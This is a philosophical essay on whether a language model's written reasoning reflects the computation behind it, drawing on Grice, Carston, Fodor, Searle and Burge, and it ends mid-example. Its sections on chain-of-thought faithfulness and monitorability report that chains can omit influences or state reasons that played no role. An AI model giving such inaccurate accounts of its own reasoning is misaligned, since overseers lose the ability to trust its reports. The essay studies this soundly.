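# Whether a system's words are a reliable guide to the thought behind them

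## What is said, what is meant, and how a model produces text

People mostly learn what someone thinks by listening to what that person says. This works well enough for daily life, but speakers sometimes leave things out, hint at them, or lie. Philosophers of language have studied this gap between words and thoughts since at least the 1950s. It has recently become a practical matter too, because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out long stretches of apparent reasoning before they answer. Readers tend to take that text as a record of how the program reached its answer.

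In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb replies, "I have to work." Her words mean that she has to work, but she wants Alan to understand that she is not coming. Suppose, going beyond the original example, that Barb's shift ends at nine, that she could still get to the party by ten, that her former husband will be there, and that she would rather not discuss him with Alan. All of this shaped her reply, but Alan could learn almost none of it from her words.

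Philosophers call what a sentence or a state of mind represents its content, which is roughly how things would have to be for it to be true. The expressed content of an output is what a competent reader of the language would take it to say, which in this case is that Barb has to work. The underlying content is what was represented in the internal states that caused the output, which here includes the end of the shift, the former husband and the awkward conversation. If Barb also had a tune in her head, the tune would not be part of the underlying content, because it did not cause her reply; she would have said the same thing without it.

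### Saying, implying and meaning

The distinction between Barb's words and her message comes from Paul Grice, a British philosopher who taught at Oxford and later at Berkeley. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, tied what a speaker says closely to the conventional meaning of the words, and introduced the verb "implicate" for what the speaker suggests or implies by saying it. (Even what is said takes some context to settle, because the linguistic meaning of a sentence often fails to fix the complete thought, a failure that philosophers call underdeterminacy.)

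In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference letter for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. He writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and that his attendance at tutorials has been regular. Both statements may be true, but neither concerns philosophy. The reader reasons that the teacher is willing to cooperate, since he wrote at all, and that he knows the pupil's work and knows the reader wants to hear about it. So the teacher must have something to convey that he is reluctant to write down, and that makes sense only if he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.

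Grice thought that hearers reason like this, or could, whenever they pick up a conversational hint. They presume that the speaker is following what Grice called the Cooperative Principle, which is to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. This principle includes more specific maxims, such as to be as informative as the occasion requires, to avoid saying what one believes to be false, and to be relevant. The inference depends on the presumption that the speaker is cooperating, so a letter that someone assembled at random from stock phrases would imply nothing about the pupil's ability in philosophy.

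Grice's earlier paper *Meaning* (1957) asked what it takes for a person to mean something. His answer was an intention with a particular structure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates with a driver who flashes her headlights at another car at night. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because he recognises her intention. Grice added the last condition to exclude cases such as showing Mr. X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs. X. The photograph would have its effect even if Mr. X had found it by accident, so Grice denied that showing it is a case of meaning something. A drawing of the same scene is different, because it will persuade Mr. X only if he sees that someone is trying to tell him something.

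In 1968, Grice revised his account after critics produced counterexamples. In the original version, a speaker making a statement intends the hearer to come to believe something. In the revised version, the speaker intends the hearer to think that the speaker believes it. On this version, to mean something by a statement is to show a belief of one's own, though the speaker selects which belief to show. Grice had already held in 1957 that a speaker's further aims are not part of what the speaker means. If I give a man information to get him to act, the action I hope for is not part of what I meant. Similarly, Barb's wish to avoid a conversation about her former husband helped cause her reply but is not part of her speaker meaning.

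Whether language models have intentions of this kind is disputed. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words need a speaker's intentions to mean anything. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) hold that a chatbot's sentence can have its ordinary meaning whether or not the chatbot means anything by it. The definition of expressed content avoids the dispute because it refers to a competent reader and not to the writer's intentions.

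### Two claims about words and thought

Two general claims about the gap between a system's words and the thought behind them are easy to confuse. The partiality claim is that expressed content reflects only part of the underlying content. The ceiling claim is that expressed content is never more complex than the underlying content. Either could be true without the other. No canonical text states them as a pair, so joining them into one argument is a reconstruction.

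If the partiality claim is true, leaving something out of what one says does not show that it was absent from one's thinking. Barb did not mention her former husband, but Alan cannot conclude from this that the man had nothing to do with it. Likewise, a detail of the question may have influenced a model's answer even if it never appears in the model's written reasoning. The reader of Grice's reference letter rightly infers from a silence that the teacher had an opinion he did not write down, as the partiality claim would lead us to expect. But the reader can infer this only by presuming that the writer is cooperative and well informed, and it is not obvious that anyone is entitled to presume the same of a language model.

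If the ceiling claim is true, complex words show that the thought behind them was at least as complex. Someone who explains an intricate chess combination must have had something at least that intricate in mind, and a model that writes an intricate proof must have done internal work at least as intricate. The inference doesn't work in reverse, since simple words may come from a complicated thought, as Barb's did. It also depends heavily on what "complex" means, which the claim doesn't define.

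### How a language model writes

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections whose numerical strengths the developers set by training. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how such a model turns text into more text. The program first splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a list of numbers. At the start, this list is the same for "it" wherever "it" occurs. Each layer then adjusts the lists to reflect the surrounding text, using a mechanism called attention that mixes into each token's list a weighted share of information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can connect "it" with "class". The list of numbers at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

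From the final activations the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

After "To be or not to", for instance, "be" might receive the highest probability. One run of the network from input to these probabilities is a forward pass. The program then selects one token, typically by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

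S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(k) is the text after k steps, starting from the user's input, M is the network together with the random draw, and ⊕ means "append". The draw already discards something. Suppose the network gives "Yes" a probability of 51% and "No" 49%. If the draw picks "Yes", the reader sees a plain "Yes" and no trace of how close it was.

Levy and colleagues compare the process to solving a problem on a whiteboard when the solver's memory resets completely every ten seconds. Between resets, the solver can read the board and add one word. A person in that position would write intermediate results on the board, would do some of the work without writing it down, and might use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread. The comparison slightly understates how much the model retains. On every pass, the network recomputes its activations for all the earlier tokens exactly as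 they were or, in practice, reuses stored copies of them, so later steps can use earlier intermediate results. But the text fully determines those activations, and the model carries no other memory from one step to the next.

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the technique began in 2022 as a way of phrasing requests. People got better answers to simple logic and mathematics problems when they showed a model worked examples or just told it to "think step by step". Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained so-called reasoning models to write such text by default.

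Writing out intermediate steps helps because a network has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass can carry out only so many steps one after another. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only as a written token that enters on the next pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that any sufficiently long sequence of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. This depends on the design. Researchers have also proposed models that feed their final activations straight back in as input without turning them into tokens, and such a model could reason at length and leave little for anyone to read.

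How developers train the model also affects how reliable the chain is. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the usual method rewards the final answer and leaves the chain ungraded, so training shapes the chain mainly through its contribution to the answer. This puts little direct pressure on the chain either to please a reader or to describe the model's process correctly. Outsiders seldom see the original chain, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep the raw chains of their reasoning models private, as Quanta Magazine reports. A published summary is one step further from the process.

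### Three candidates for the thought behind the text

"The thought behind Barb's words" could mean what was in her mind when she said "work". It could also mean her whole deliberation from hearing the question to finishing the reply, including anything she muttered to herself, or just the consideration that settled the matter. The phrase is ambiguous in the same way for a language model, and the meaning we choose affects how well the partiality and ceiling claims hold up.

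The narrowest candidate for the thought is the set of activations in the one forward pass that produced a token. These activations have content only if they represent something. Millière and Buckner report that theories of representation have converged on two main requirements: a state must reliably carry information about a thing, and the system must use that information in what it does next. If the thought is the state in one pass, the partiality claim is easy to believe, since a pass involves a great many numbers and yields one token. The ceiling claim becomes harder to defend as the text gets longer, because a page of reasoning takes hundreds of passes and may well contain more than any one of them did.

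A much wider candidate for the thought is the whole run: every forward pass from the prompt to the last token, together with the text already written. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat generation in roughly this way, as one large circuit in which copies of the network are wired together so that the output of each feeds into later ones. The whiteboard example supports this view, since the forgetful solver could not have solved the problem without the board. But on this view the text is part of the thought as well as its expression. That makes the ceiling claim seem almost automatic, because a thought could hardly be simpler than something it includes, so the claim may not tell us much about the network.

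The remaining candidate is whatever in the run caused the final answer, which may exclude much of the run. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 experiment by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the "thinking steps" of openly available reasoning models had minimal causal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. The figure may not apply to the strongest current models, but it shows that a step can be part of the run and have almost no effect on the answer. People who ask why a model answered as it did usually want to know this cause, but it can be missing from the chain of thought, or something else can be given in its place.

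### What a reliable guide would be

A text could be a reliable guide to the thought behind it by being complete, accurate in what it states, or merely useful as evidence. Levy and colleagues have a toy example that separates completeness from accuracy. A program computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems, and writes down each one (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) before computing the next. To reach 42, it multiplies earlier numbers in pairs and adds the products: 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. Every number on the page is right, but the multiplications are missing, so the page is accurate but incomplete. Now suppose the program adds ten to each number before writing it and subtracts ten when reading it back. The page shows 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program subtracts ten from the last number before reporting 42. The program works as well as before, but a reader who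 takes "24" literally is mistaken about what it computed. The page is still useful as evidence, because someone could compare it with the page from a faulty run and see at which step the two diverged.

A model's explanation is incomplete if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, and it contains a misstatement if it describes a reason or step that played no part in producing the answer. Researchers often discuss both problems under the heading of faithfulness, the degree to which a written explanation matches the process that produced the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes the two, noting that chains of thought often make false claims about a model's reasons and probably also omit a great deal. It adds that chains of thought are attractive because they are already in sentences, unlike activations.

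The least demanding standard is that a system's words be useful as evidence of its thought. Korbak and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be informative about a reasoning process without representing all of it. Even a false statement can be useful evidence. Suppose Barb has the evening off but turns down a party by saying "I have to work." A friend who knows her schedule learns from the lie that she does not want to go.

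The partiality claim implies only that an account is incomplete; every sentence in it may still be true. If the ceiling claim holds, an elaborate false alibi is still evidence that the liar had at least that much in mind, and an elaborate chain of thought is evidence of the same about a model, even where it describes steps the model never took.

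## Why a sentence conveys only part of the thought behind it

Barb kept quiet about her former husband on purpose. But speakers leave things out even when they have nothing to hide. Many philosophers and linguists think that almost every sentence conveys only part of the thought behind it. Their main evidence is underdeterminacy, the gap between a complete thought and a sentence's linguistic meaning (roughly what a dictionary and a grammar book would supply).

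In *Linguistic Meaning, Communicated Meaning and Cognitive Pragmatics*, Carston discusses a conversation in which Ann asks Bob whether they should play tennis, and Bob answers, "It's raining." Ann concludes that they won't play. Her conclusion follows only if it is raining where they would play, since rain in Aberdeen does not stop a match in London. So the thought Bob conveys must include a place, although no word in his sentence refers to one.

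Someone who says "Everyone left" at the end of a party also puts only part of her thought into words. She is thinking about the guests, perhaps leaving out herself and the person she is talking to, but nothing in the sentence specifies this group.

A possessive doesn't specify how the two things it links are related. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique point out in *Thought, Language and the Argument from Explicitness* that "John's car is empty" could be about the car John owns, the one he is driving or the one he likes best. This gap is harder to ignore than the missing place in "It's raining", which could just about be taken to mean that it is raining somewhere or other, and that is true or false. Until we know how John is related to the car, we don't have a definite claim.

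An ambiguous sentence can express two thoughts, but the speaker normally has only one of them in mind. "The chicken is ready to eat" may be about a hungry bird or a cooked one. A cook who says it means the cooked one, and probably never notices the other reading.

Even an ordinary word can convey only part of what a speaker means. Carston imagines a witness at a murder trial who says of the accused, "He was upset but he wasn't upset." Taken literally, this is a contradiction. The witness means that the man was distressed, but not in the way that leads someone to kill his wife, and both of these ideas are more specific than the word "upset". A word can also be more specific than the thought behind it. A diner who complains that a steak is "raw" usually knows that the kitchen has cooked it a little, so the strict meaning of the word includes something the diner doesn't believe.

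Some philosophers of language, among them Jason Stanley, think that such sentences contain more than we hear. On their view, "All the students have gone on strike" has an unpronounced slot for a particular group of students. Their evidence is that other words in the sentence can make the group vary. "In every department all their students have gone on strike" is about a different group for each department. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique object that, by the same test, "Your eyes are green" would have a slot for a shade of green, which is hard to believe. The claim that a sentence conveys only part of a thought depends little on who is right, because a hearer could learn from the slot only that the speaker has some group in mind. She would still have to work out which group from the situation.

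### Shorthand or necessity

Sentences leave out part of a thought partly because speakers save effort. In another of Carston's examples, she comes into the kitchen at breakfast, sees her companion searching a low cupboard for the marmalade, and says, "On the top shelf." She doesn't need to mention marmalade, because he is already thinking about it. In her view, speakers generally choose words to keep the hearer's effort down, not to be as explicit as possible. If this were the only reason, leaving things out would be a habit, and a speaker with enough patience could put the whole thought into words.

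In *Thoughts and Utterances* (2002), Carston describes underdeterminacy as "an essential feature of natural language" and denies that any sentence encodes a thought that stays the same in every context. Burton-Roberts (2005), in *Robyn Carston on semantics, pragmatics and ‘encoding’*, explains her reasoning that thoughts are private and that people think in terms centred on themselves and their own surroundings. A speaker can therefore convey a thought well enough for a hearer to form a similar one, but cannot encode it completely in a public language.

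Burton-Roberts finds much of this persuasive, but he notes that Carston often hedges, writing that sentences "virtually never" or "seldom if ever" encode a complete proposition. He suggests that "Humans are mammals" may encode one. A few general truths like this would not affect the claim for most conversation, but they count against the idea that underdeterminacy has no exceptions.

The step from underdeterminacy to the partiality claim faces a further difficulty, because context can supply what the words leave out. Any competent listener in Ann's position would take Bob to be saying that it is raining at the tennis courts, so the place is part of the expressed content. Underdeterminacy supports the partiality claim most strongly for someone who has the words without the situation, such as a stranger who finds "It's raining" on a scrap of paper. Ann has the context, but she still can't recover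 everything. On Carston's account she misses the private side of Bob's thought, and she also misses anything he considered and chose not to mention.

### Fodor's argument that thought comes first

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher, argued for decades that people think in an inner "language of thought" distinct from English or any other spoken language. In *Language, Thought and Compositionality* (2001), he used the inexplicitness of sentences to settle the old question of whether words get their meaning from thoughts or thoughts get theirs from words. *Can Compositionality Solve the Thought-or-Language Problem?* (Krempel, 2019) reconstructs his argument roughly as follows.

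1. Either sentences get their content from thoughts or thoughts get theirs from sentences, so one of the two must have its content in its own right.
2. Whatever has content in its own right must be compositional, which means that the content of the whole comes from the contents of the parts and the way they fit together.
3. Anything compositional must also be explicit: its content can include nothing that its parts and their arrangement do not supply.
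4. The content of a sentence is the thought it expresses, and sentences are often inexplicit about those thoughts. So language is not compositional.
5. A thought can't be inexplicit about its own content, because "a thought just is its content". So thought, unlike language, is compositional.
6. Therefore thought has its content in its own right, and language borrows its content from thought.

Fodor insisted on compositionality because it explains how people understand new sentences. In Krempel's example, an English speaker understands "Twenty blue monkeys dance tango in Japan" at first sight by knowing the words and how English combines them. Compositionality also explains why anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can understand "Mary loves John". Fodor thought the same held for thinking, since anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

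Fodor illustrated the inexplicitness of sentences with someone who gives the time in the middle of the afternoon by saying, "It's three o'clock." The speaker's thought is that it is three in the afternoon, here and now, but no part of the sentence corresponds to "afternoon". Fodor thought that either the sentence has a different content from the thought, or it has the same content but the meanings of its parts don't add up to that content. He called the first option "preposterous" and accepted the second.

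But the first option is a standard view in the philosophy of language, as Krempel points out. On that view, "It's three o'clock" has a thin content that any English speaker can work out from the words, and people use the sentence to assert richer things on particular occasions. The partiality claim holds whether or not this view is right. If the sentence has only the thin content, it has less content than the thought, and even if it has the thought's full content, the words alone don't supply all of it.

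This independence is useful because Fodor's argument for his larger conclusion appears to be circular, as Krempel charges. To show that "It's three o'clock" is not compositional, he assumes that its content is whatever thought it expresses. Someone who believed that thoughts get their content from sentences would not grant that assumption. Similarly, he can be sure that thoughts are explicit only by assuming that they don't get their content from anything else. Krempel adds that explicit thoughts need not be compositional, since each thought might be a single unit with no parts. She accepts that language may well get its content from thought, and denies only that compositionality can show this.

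Fodor also weakened his own best-known argument that thought is compositional. He had argued that thought, like language, allows endless new combinations, and that compositionality explains how both do so. But if language manages this without being compositional, thought might too. In 2008 he suggested that language only appears to allow endless new combinations, and that this appearance comes from thought. Krempel replies that the link between "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" surely has something to do with the words and grammar they share. She prefers to say that compositionality comes in degrees, so the words of an inexplicit sentence still limit what it can mean.

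A 2012 reply by the philosopher L. Clapp is a greater threat to the partiality claim itself. Clapp took a thought's content to be the conditions under which it would be true, and argued that thoughts, like sentences, probably don't make all of those conditions explicit. If so, anyone who denies that language is compositional because it is inexplicit should say the same of thought. Krempel defends Fodor by arguing that he never equated a thought's content with its truth conditions, which seems a fair reading of Fodor. But this defense makes the explicitness of thought close to a matter of definition, and we still don't know whether people's thoughts contain the details that their sentences lack.

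In *Are mental representations underdeterminacy-free?*, Picazo discusses Carston's example of an old aluminium kettle that has turned black after years of use. "The kettle is black" is true if we mean how it looks now, and false if we mean its original colour. Carston and Fodor would say that the sentence expresses a different, fully specific thought in each case. Picazo asks why a thought should be more specific than the sentence, since the same thought might be true in one setting and false in another.

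The philosopher John Perry made a related point in 1986 with an imaginary people, the Z-landers, who never travel and have no contact with anywhere else. When Z-landers think about rain, they don't need to represent where it is falling, because for them it is always the same place. If some of our own thoughts about the weather are like theirs, "It's raining" may express the whole thought, and the place may be part of the thinker's situation but not of her thought. But a woman on the phone to her sister in another city has to keep track of whose weather they are discussing, even if both just say "It's raining." So we can't tell what a thought contains just from what we would have to add to the sentence to make it precise.

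### Whether people could think in sentences

Vicente and Martínez-Manrique defend a simpler relative of Fodor's argument, which they call the argument from explicitness. Its premises are that whatever people think in must be explicit and that natural languages are not explicit. They conclude that people do not think in any natural language. Their main target is a view that the philosopher Peter Carruthers once held but has since given up, that much human thinking consists of sentences in the thinker's own language. The argument does not assume that language is non-compositional. Even if the meaning of a sentence is built from the meanings of its parts, the sentence can still need a context to complete it if those parts are vague about what they contribute.

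They support the first premise by pointing out that a hearer has to use context to interpret an inexplicit sentence. If our inner sentences were inexplicit, something in the mind would have to interpret them. If it used a second inexplicit language, that language would need interpreting too. The process has to end somewhere, and they conclude that it ends in a medium that needs no interpretation. The example of the Z-landers suggests a way around this conclusion. A thought might need no interpreter if the thinker's situation settles what the thought is about and the thinker simply acts on it.

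Vicente and Martínez-Manrique have a better argument against minimalists, philosophers who hold that a sentence such as "John is ready" already expresses a complete thought, namely that John is ready. They ask what anyone would do after thinking only that. A person who thinks about whether John is ready thinks of him as ready for his lecture, say, or for having a baby, and these thoughts lead to different actions. Someone who overhears the sentence on a bus may well have only the bare thought, but the speaker almost certainly had a fuller one. The missing detail affects what the speaker goes on to do, which gives us a reason to believe in it that does not depend on any theory of meaning.

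They also appeal to introspection. Even people who believe they think in words mostly find fragments in their heads rather than whole sentences, with two or three words standing in for a complete thought. A person talking to herself can be extremely brief because her listener already knows nearly everything she knows. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique suggest that the fragments help her hold a thought in mind, examine it and return to it later, but are not the thought itself. Introspection is weak evidence about how thinking works, but if they are right, what people say to themselves is even less complete than what they say to others.

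### Whether a speaker could say it all

Speakers may still be able to be fully explicit if they take more trouble. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique call a language explicit in the strong sense if every one of its sentences fixes a complete thought without help from context, and English fails this test. A language is explicit in the weak sense if, for every thought its speakers want to express, it has some sentence that fixes that thought. It is less clear whether English meets this weaker standard. We can make "John's car is empty" more explicit by saying "The car owned by John is empty", but "empty" still needs spelling out, perhaps as "has nobody inside", and then so does "inside". Even "Those leaves are green" can be true or false of dead leaves painted green, depending on why we want to know. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique do not claim that the spelling out would go on for ever, but they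 think a sentence that completed it would be long and probably unmanageable.

The American philosopher John Searle was more optimistic. In *Speech Acts* (1969), he proposed that whatever can be meant can be said, which he called the principle of expressibility. He allowed that a particular language might lack the means to express something, but held that its speakers could in principle enrich it with new terms or other devices. If he was right, any gap between what a speaker means and what she says can in principle be closed.

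Searle's later work made this principle harder to believe. In a 1978 essay that *A contextualist challenge* quotes, he argued that the literal meaning of many sentences depends on background assumptions that "could not all be realized in the semantic structure of the sentence". One of his examples, "The cat is on the mat", seems clear until we imagine the cat and the mat drifting through outer space, where there is no gravity and so neither is above the other. We could add a clause about gravity, but the longer sentence would rest on further assumptions. *Can we say what we mean?* (2009) concludes that the principle works better as a strategy for philosophy than as a guarantee, since what people actually say may still carry too much or too little meaning.

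However, these assumptions may not support the partiality claim. Someone who says that the cat is on the mat isn't normally thinking about gravity. If gravity is not represented in her mind at all, it is not part of what she means or of the underlying content, so the sentence has left out nothing that she thought.

Another argument suggests that even if Searle was right, sentences may be unable in principle to convey the whole thought behind them. His principle covers only what a speaker means, and the thought includes more than that. Suppose Barb relents and tells Alan everything: when her shift ends, who will be at the party and why she would rather not discuss it. Something, perhaps guilt, made her decide to be frank, and it helped cause her reply without appearing in it. She could mention the guilt too, but something would have prompted that as well. This is not a proof, because Barb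 might try to stop the regress by saying that guilt is behind everything she is telling him, including this very sentence. But people rarely talk like this, and she would have to know her own motives perfectly to get it right.

### Putting a thought into a line of words

Psychologists who study speech have described where some of this content is lost. In *Speaking* (1989), the Dutch psycholinguist Willem Levelt divided speech production into stages. The speaker first decides which information to include and what to put first, forming what Levelt called a preverbal message, a structured representation that is not yet in words. She then finds words and a grammatical form for the message, works out how it will sound, and moves her lips and tongue. She monitors her speech throughout and can catch some mistakes before she utters them.

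On this model, most of what lay behind Barb's "I have to work" is left out before she chooses any words. Her former husband figures in her planning, but the preverbal message may contain little more than that she has to work. Her sentence could therefore match the message closely and still reveal very little of the thinking that led to it. The message may also contain things she would not otherwise have thought about, because a language can require them. An English speaker, for instance, normally has to choose a tense even when the time of an event doesn't matter to anyone.

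Speech also comes out one word at a time, while much of what people think about has no such order. Someone describing her flat may know how all the rooms fit together, but she has to mention one of them first. Levelt asked people to describe networks of coloured dots joined by lines. When they came to a fork, they tended to describe the shorter branch first, so they had to remember the fork for less time before going back to it. The order reflected the limits of the speaker's memory, so a listener would have been wrong to take it as a sign of what mattered most to the speaker.

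## Whether a sentence can be more complex than the thought behind it

The ceiling claim holds that no sentence conveys more than the thought behind it contained. This seems natural if most sentences convey only part of a thought. A speaker can lose details when she puts a thought into words, but it is hard to see where she would pick up new ones. The following argument for the claim is a reconstruction that combines the views of several philosophers.

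1. A sincere sentence expresses a thought that the speaker has.
2. A sentence expresses a distinction only if the speaker draws that distinction in her thought.
3. So the thought contains every distinction that the sentence expresses.
4. Anything that contains all of those distinctions has at least as much structure as the sentence.
5. So a sincere sentence is never more complex than the thought it expresses.

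A distinction here is any way of separating one possibility from another. "The cat is at the vet" separates cats from dogs, vets from grocers, and the present from the past. If D(S) is the set of distinctions in the sentence and D(T) is the set in the thought, step 3 amounts to D(S) ⊆ D(T), and step 5 to |D(S)| ≤ |D(T)|, where the bars mean the number of distinctions in a set. This count is a crude measure of complexity, and under some mathematical measures a part can be more complex than the whole, but it is good enough for testing the premises.

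In *Psychic Structures*, McGinn supports the argument on the grounds that people can think whatever they can say, "more or less", so every English sentence corresponds to a thought that a competent English speaker could have. The thought that the cat has been to the vet differs from the thought that it will go there, and a speaker who can have both needs something in her thinking that distinguishes past from future, as tense does in a sentence. McGinn concludes that thought must have at least as much structure as grammar.

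McGinn describes what speakers are able to think, but the ceiling claim also requires that a speaker actually have the thought when she says the sentence. Someone who reads "The cat has been to the vet" off an optician's chart could think about the cat, but she may be thinking only about the letters. According to *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought*, Fodor argued in 1987 that the function of language is to express thought, so that to understand a sentence is to grasp the thought it conveys. The optician's patient understands what she reads, so on this view the thought does at least pass through her mind. The argument doesn't cover a person who says a sentence without understanding it.

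### Fodor on learning a language

Fodor had argued more ambitiously in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can learn a language with more expressive power than the system they already think in. Expressive power is the range of things that a language or a mind can represent.

Fodor assumed that people learn words by forming hypotheses and testing them. To learn "cat", a child has to form the hypothesis that the word applies to cats. She can do this only if she can already represent cats in some inner medium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) illustrates the process with laboratory experiments in which people work out the meaning of an invented word from examples. If a "dax" is anything small or red, the learner works this out by combining the concepts "small",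 "red" and "or", all of which she had before the experiment.

Fodor saw two possibilities for any new word. It may stand for a combination of concepts the learner already has, like "dax", in which case it adds nothing she could not have thought before. Or it may stand for a concept that no such combination captures, but then she would need that concept to frame the correct hypothesis, and without it she could never test that hypothesis. Rule and Piantadosi compare the conclusion to a fact about the programming language Python: no code written in Python can make the language able to express something it could not express before. Amini (2023), in *Fodor on Concepts and Language*, puts the point in terms of the things a word applies to, saying that nobody can learn a word for a class of things she could not already pick out.

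If most ordinary words stand for concepts that do not break down into simpler ones, it notoriously follows that people never learn those concepts, including the concept of a carburettor. Fodor called such concepts innate, meaning only that people do not learn them. He allowed that experience might trigger them, or that someone might in principle acquire one from a bump on the head. He was still uneasy about this, and wrote "I am not convinced myself" at the end of a 1981 paper on the subject.

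Most critics reply that testing hypotheses is not the only way to learn. The psychologist Susan Carey, for example, argues that children build wholly new number concepts by analogy. Fodor and the philosopher Georges Rey objected that her account presupposes the concepts it is supposed to explain. The dispute continues, but the ceiling claim doesn't depend on its outcome. Fodor compared a language with what the learner could think *before* she learned it, whereas the ceiling claim is about how a sentence compares with what the speaker thinks when she says it. If Carey is right, a child may come to have thoughts about the number seven that she couldn't have before, but she already has them by the time she talks about seven things and understands what she is saying.

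Even if Fodor were right, that would not establish the ceiling claim either, because his argument is about what a speaker could think. Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this limitation while making a different point. They argue that human minds are Turing-universal, which means that with unlimited time and memory they could carry out any computation. If so, and if concepts are computations, then no language could express a concept that the mind could not, in principle, represent. This comparison between a whole language and a whole mind gives the same result for every sentence, so we can't use it to judge how much thought went into a particular one.

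Actual people have limited memories, so a vocabulary can let them think things that they could not otherwise have held together. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time. It cannot form a thought that needs six. But if it gives names to two groups of three symbols, it can form the six-symbol thought by combining the two names. They add that Fodor conceded much the same about the benefits of learning a natural language.

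Names also create a difficulty for the claim that a speaker draws every distinction in her sentence. A woman who says "They've taken out a mortgage" may have little more than the word in mind, though a mortgage involves a loan, interest, a house and the lender's right to take the house. A defender of the claim can reply that she has these details in memory, since she would not be puzzled to hear that the bank was threatening to repossess, and so they are part of what she thinks even if she isn't attending to them. This seems right, but the reply works only because she knows the details herself.

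### Grammar that corresponds to nothing in the thought

The linguists Culicover and Jackendoff, in *The simpler syntax hypothesis*, support the ceiling claim on different grounds. They hold that a sentence's grammatical structure is only as complex as people need it to be to interpret the sentence, and that meaning often has more structure than grammar does. In "Ozzie tried not to drink", we understand that Ozzie is both the one trying and the one who might drink, although the sentence mentions him only once. Many linguists explain this by putting an unpronounced pronoun before "drink". Culicover and Jackendoff think there is no such pronoun and that hearers simply interpret Ozzie as having both roles.

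Their best evidence comes from very short replies. Suppose someone says that Ozzie claims that Harriet has been drinking, and a friend answers, "Yeah, scotch." The friend means that Harriet has been drinking scotch. If the first speaker had said that Ozzie *fantasizes* that Harriet has been drinking, the same answer would mean that scotch was part of Ozzie's fantasy. If the speaker had said that Ozzie *doubts* that she has been drinking, the answer would make no sense. All three remarks have the same grammar, so a hearer must fill in the answer from the remark's meaning rather than by copying its grammatical structure.

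The rival view posits hidden elements wherever the meaning requires them, so on that view a sentence has roughly as much structure as the thought it expresses. The ceiling claim is compatible with this too, since it rules out only sentences with more structure than the thought. Culicover and Jackendoff object that the rival view would leave creatures without language unable to combine ideas, which is hard to reconcile with how other primates plan and keep track of their companions. They suggest that such animals may have highly structured thoughts but no way to express them.

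However, Culicover and Jackendoff also describe grammatical structure that has no meaning. English speakers insert "do" in "Did you see that?", while Italian speakers use no such word. In another example, someone looking for scissors points to a pair and says, "Those." She uses the plural because "scissors" is a plural word, though she presumably has a single object in mind. So McGinn's conclusion is slightly too strong if he means that thought must match grammar feature for feature. The ceiling claim has to be about content, and the plural in "those" adds nothing to the content.

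### Words the speaker does not understand

Suppose a six-year-old has memorized Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number, but doesn't know what a prime is. She recites that if you multiply together any list of primes and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the result must have a prime factor that is not on the list. A competent listener takes her words to express an argument in several steps. But she produced them from a memory of words in a certain order, which is quite complex in its way but doesn't represent anything about numbers.

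The obvious defence is that the child isn't sincerely asserting anything. She is passing on a thought of Euclid's, and Euclid certainly had at least as much in mind as his proof contains. This keeps the first premise true by changing whose thought is meant. It also makes the conclusion less useful, because a listener with only the words can infer that somebody understood the proof, but not that the child did.

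Sincerity is also the wrong test, because the girl may firmly believe what she is reciting just because her teacher said it was true. The premise has to require that the speaker understand what she says. This doesn't make the ceiling claim trivial, even though nobody can understand more than she understands, because we can often find out whether someone understands a sentence without relying on the sentence itself. If we give the girl the list 2, 3, 5 and ask her to run the argument on it, she will get 31 if she understands, and will probably start reciting again if she doesn't.

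Children learn to chant "one, two, three, four, five" well before they can use the words to count. On Carey's account, as Rule and Piantadosi describe it, the number words are at first empty placeholders. The child later connects the early ones with small groups of objects, and then generalises to the rest of the list. Until then, her counting means more to an adult listener than it does to her. It is hard to say exactly when the chanting begins to express a thought, and many adults are in the same position with legal or medical terms.

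### Words whose meaning other people fix

The philosopher Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979) describes a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He then tells his doctor that he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised but accepts the correction, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

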